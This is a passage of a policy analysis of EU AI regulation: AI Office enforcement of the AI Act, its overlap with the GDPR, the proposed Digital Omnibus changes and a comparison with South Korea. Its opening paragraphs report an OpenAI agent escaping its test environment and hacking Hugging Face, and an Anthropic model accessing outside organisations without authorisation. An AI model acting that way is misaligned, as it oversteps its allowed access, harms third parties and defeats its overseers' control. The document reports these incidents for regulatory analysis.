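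The safety questions followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

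On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

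Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts testing before release, and this exemption might apply because OpenAI's agent broke out of a test. That may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market. If the exemption does apply, the Act has a serious gap, because a model that can break into other companies' systems is dangerous even before its release.

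The Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups say that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, withdrawals and fines.

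It is too early to call this enforcement weak after only four months. But the companies can keep selling their models while they answer the AI Office, whereas ChatGPT was switched off in Italy while OpenAI answered the Garante.

### What the AI Act leaves to data protection authorities

Only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and data protection authorities have no formal part in it. The 2026 changes also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of certain AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT and Grok probably fall into these groups. A company may therefore answer to the Commission under the AI Act and to Ireland's data protection authority under the GDPR for the same chatbot.

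Each country must name at least one market surveillance authority to enforce the Act's other rules. In July 2024 the EDPB asked governments to give this job to the data protection authorities. The Act mostly leaves the choice to governments, but for some high-risk systems used in policing, migration and the courts, they must choose either a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires every national authority to have staff with a thorough knowledge of personal data protection. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces the Act against EU institutions and may attend meetings of the board of national representatives, but cannot vote.

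The two laws can also complement each other. Vincenzo Tiani of the Future of Privacy Forum told Andrews that disclosures under the AI Act might help regulators notice when a company is not complying. For example, a privacy authority could use a public summary of training data to see which websites a developer had scraped, without having to open an inquiry.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. They are part of a package that it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal shares the name Digital Omnibus with the changes to the AI Act, but it is separate from them and is not yet law.

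Developers already rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for training AI, but others dispute that the law allows this. A new article would confirm that it does in principle. White reported that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister whose government chaired the talks, said the package would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness.

The EDPB and the EDPS consider the article unnecessary. In their joint opinion, summarised in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they point out that Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interests as a legal basis in some cases. Unlike Opinion 28/2024, the new article would bind the courts, but it would also leave open how many safeguards are enough.

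noyb calls the governments' version "digital expropriation". It argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's rights, even for chats and posts from decades ago, and that the largest US companies would gain most because they hold the most data.

The second argument is stronger than the first. According to KIberblick, the text refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, so companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own. noyb also says that the safeguards the governments added, including the right to object, would apply anyway. This is mostly right, but KIberblick reads the text as extending the right to object to AI processing on any legal basis, which would be new for, say, a company relying on a contract.

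The governments would allow special category data to remain in AI training sets if the company did not set out to collect them. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

The EDPB and the EDPS support the aim but want clearer limits, and safeguards from development through to use. An explicit exception would at least give developers more legal certainty than the comparison with search engines they have to rely on today. It probably would not help the maker of a companion app such as Replika, which would struggle to argue that the sensitive data in its users' conversations is incidental.

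The AI Act's Omnibus has already widened a different exception. Developers and users of many kinds of AI may now process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. For example, a bank could use data on ethnicity to check whether its system treats applicants unfairly.

Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) explains that the Commission presented its narrower definition of personal data as following the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPB and the EDPS replied that the proposal went clearly beyond the ruling and would significantly narrow the GDPR. They also objected to letting the Commission decide which pseudonymised data are no longer personal.

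The governments kept the existing definition but added an article on pseudonymised data that brings back part of the idea. Suppose a developer buys customer service chats in which the seller has replaced names with codes. The chats would not be personal data in the developer's hands if it had no means of identifying the customers, but they would become personal data again if it passed them to someone who could. This is close to what the court held, so it would change the law less than the Commission's version. It could still matter a great deal for training, because a developer could buy data without the GDPR applying to it, even though the GDPR would have applied if the developer had collected the data itself.

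Accounts of the governments' vote in October 2026 differ on Germany's position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) and KIberblick report that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. noyb wrote that Germany supported the change. Both accounts may be right, because Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

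Parliament is further from an agreed position than the governments are. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political groups were still far apart in October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the governments. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry complained the EU's reforms were too slow, while digital rights groups complained they went too far.

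If the changes pass, they would make it harder to challenge AI training itself. They would have less effect on most of the kinds of cases authorities have brought, which concerned failures to inform people properly, missing records and absent age checks. For example, a company would still need to prove that it had chosen a legal basis in time, which OpenAI could not do.

### Why data protection law has been useful

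The best argument for using data protection law is that it was already in force. Without the GDPR, an EU regulator worried about a chatbot in 2023 would have had to rely on consumer law or wait for dedicated AI law.

Privacy authorities have also shown that they will use their strongest power, which is to order a company to stop processing people's data. Italy's authority has done this to the companies behind ChatGPT, Replika, DeepSeek and the nudification app Clothoff. The AI Office's power to withdraw a model may be just as effective, but developers can't yet know how readily the Office would use it.

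Data protection authorities also have the advantage of independence, because under the GDPR nobody may instruct them how to decide a case. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, so the institution that would fine OpenAI also promotes the European AI industry and is seeking an international agreement on AI with the United States, home to most of the leading developers. This gives companies and foreign governments more ways to put pressure on the Commission than on the Garante. Weak enforcement isn't inevitable, though, since the Commission has fined US technology companies billions of euros under competition law.

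Ordinary people can start a case under the GDPR, too. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could complain that ChatGPT had falsely called him a murderer and ask an authority to have the answer deleted. The AI Office accepts complaints about developers, but the AI Act gives Holmen no right to have a false statement about him corrected.

### Risks that involve no personal data

The most serious objection is that data protection law does not cover harms that involve no personal data. A model could help someone write malicious software or make a pathogen without processing any information about an identifiable person. An authority could ban the model for a poor privacy notice, but it would have to lift the ban once the notice was fixed, even if the model still gave good advice on making weapons.

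The GDPR is an awkward fit even for the Hugging Face hack. If an AI agent breaks into a company and reaches its customers' records, that company has to report the breach to its data protection authority. The agent's developer may also have duties, but the GDPR does not require it to test what its agents can break into.

Now that the AI Act covers these risks, privacy authorities arguably will not need to, provided that the AI Office enforces the Act. This argument is weaker for the period before August 2026, when developers released much more capable models and no EU regulator could hold them to rules on cyberattacks or weapons.

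Another reply is that privacy supervision can improve safety indirectly. When Ireland's DPC reviewed ChatGPT Agent before its launch, it had OpenAI demonstrate the guardrails. But the DPC was looking for risks to personal data, and it could not have blocked the launch on the grounds that the agent might damage a power grid.

The two aims can also conflict. A chatbot's operator has to analyse conversations to notice that someone is planning a cyberattack, and most of those conversations are innocent and some are intimate. The GDPR doesn't forbid this, and preventing attacks is clearly a legitimate interest, but the operator has to limit how much it reads, how long it keeps the results and what else it uses them for. The AI Office has asked developers how they monitor the use of their models, so some may soon have to convince it that their monitoring is adequate while also convincing a data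 protection authority that it isn't excessive.

Data protection law also fits general-purpose models poorly. Ruschemeier argues that the law ties the use of data to a purpose, while developers build these models without settling in advance what they will be used for. The AI Act starts from the premise that such models can have many uses.

### Disagreement between authorities

Data protection authorities have answered the same questions differently. Hamburg's authority argued that language models store no personal data, and five months later the EDPB concluded that they can store it. In 2025 the law firm Slaughter and May contrasted Italy's fines with the more collaborative approach of Ireland and the UK. A developer can get a different impression from each authority of whether it may train on public posts.

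The EDPB's opinion on AI models and its draft guidelines on scraping have narrowed the differences between authorities, though both came long after the first cases. Disagreement has also had a benefit, because Italy could act in March 2023 without waiting for less worried authorities, and the changes it obtained reached users elsewhere in Europe.

Moving a question from privacy law to AI law does not necessarily make the answer more uniform. The AI Act has a single regulator for general-purpose models, which avoids contradictory decisions, but the rest of the Act depends on national authorities, much like the GDPR. Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

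### Staff and budgets

Most of the evidence that privacy authorities lack resources comes from the authorities themselves and people who work with them, rather than from budget figures. An adviser at Lithuania's authority told Andrews that it was "not feasible to track every new AI product on the market". Authorities must handle AI on top of ordinary complaints about employers, cameras and spam, and few have engineering staff to match a large developer's.

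The shortage has probably mattered less so far than one might expect. The Garante needed only a private browsing window and an invented email address to find that Replika's age gate failed. Lawyers can read a privacy policy or ask for a missing risk assessment without help from machine learning researchers. Sweden's authority told Andrews that it also learns about new technology when companies show it their products before release.

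Technical staff will matter much more when an authority has to decide whether a model contains personal data, or whether a developer has removed someone's data from it. If an authority can't design its own tests, it has to take the company's results largely on trust. Hiring alone may not solve this, because specialists can earn far more at AI companies.

One possible answer is to let privacy authorities use the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which would be cheaper than building a laboratory in every capital. The panel advises the AI Office, and national authorities can also call on it, though they may have to pay and can do so only to enforce the AI Act. A privacy authority investigating a model under the GDPR has no right to the panel's help, even if it needs the same test.

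The Act also requires governments to give their authorities adequate money and staff, and to report every two years on whether they have. The GDPR has required adequate resources since 2018, yet authorities still complain of shortages, so the obligation alone guarantees little. Regular reports would at least make it easier to see which governments ignore it.

### Delayed products

Companies warn that strict enforcement will keep new products out of Europe. Some delays are well documented. Google postponed Bard by a month, for example, and Meta paused training on Europeans' posts for much longer.

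It's harder to say how much of a delay a privacy authority causes. In June 2024 Meta said it could not yet launch its AI assistant in Europe because the product would be second-rate without European data. It launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before it began training on those data, so the data were less essential than Meta had suggested. Also in June 2024, Apple said it would hold back AI features in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so abolishing the GDPR would not have brought those features to Europe sooner.

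Delays do some harm, as the fall in Italian developers' productivity during the ChatGPT ban suggests. A month's wait for a proper risk assessment is probably worthwhile if the assessment changes the product, but not if it only produces a longer privacy policy. The DPC's early reviews can reduce the harm, but only if companies come forward in time. A company that shows the DPC its plans a week before launch is partly responsible for any delay that follows.

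### South Korea's two regulators

South Korea has had both kinds of law in force since 22 January 2026, when its AI Basic Act took effect. The act requires companies to tell people when a product uses generative AI and to label its output. Developers of models trained with exceptional amounts of computing power must also assess and reduce the risks. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which also promotes the country's AI industry, enforces the act.

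The penalties under South Korea's AI Basic Act are much lower than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. South Korea's privacy commission, the PIPC, can fine a company a percentage of its turnover. It ordered the destruction of AI models in the Kakao Pay case, and it got DeepSeek to withdraw its app and change how it handled data.

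In the EU, the AI Office's powers over models are roughly as strong as a privacy authority's powers over data. South Korea's AI law covers risks outside privacy law, such as unsafe models that process no personal data, but its maximum fine would be negligible for a large developer. For a company whose chatbot handles personal data, the PIPC is still the regulator that poses the greatest risk.
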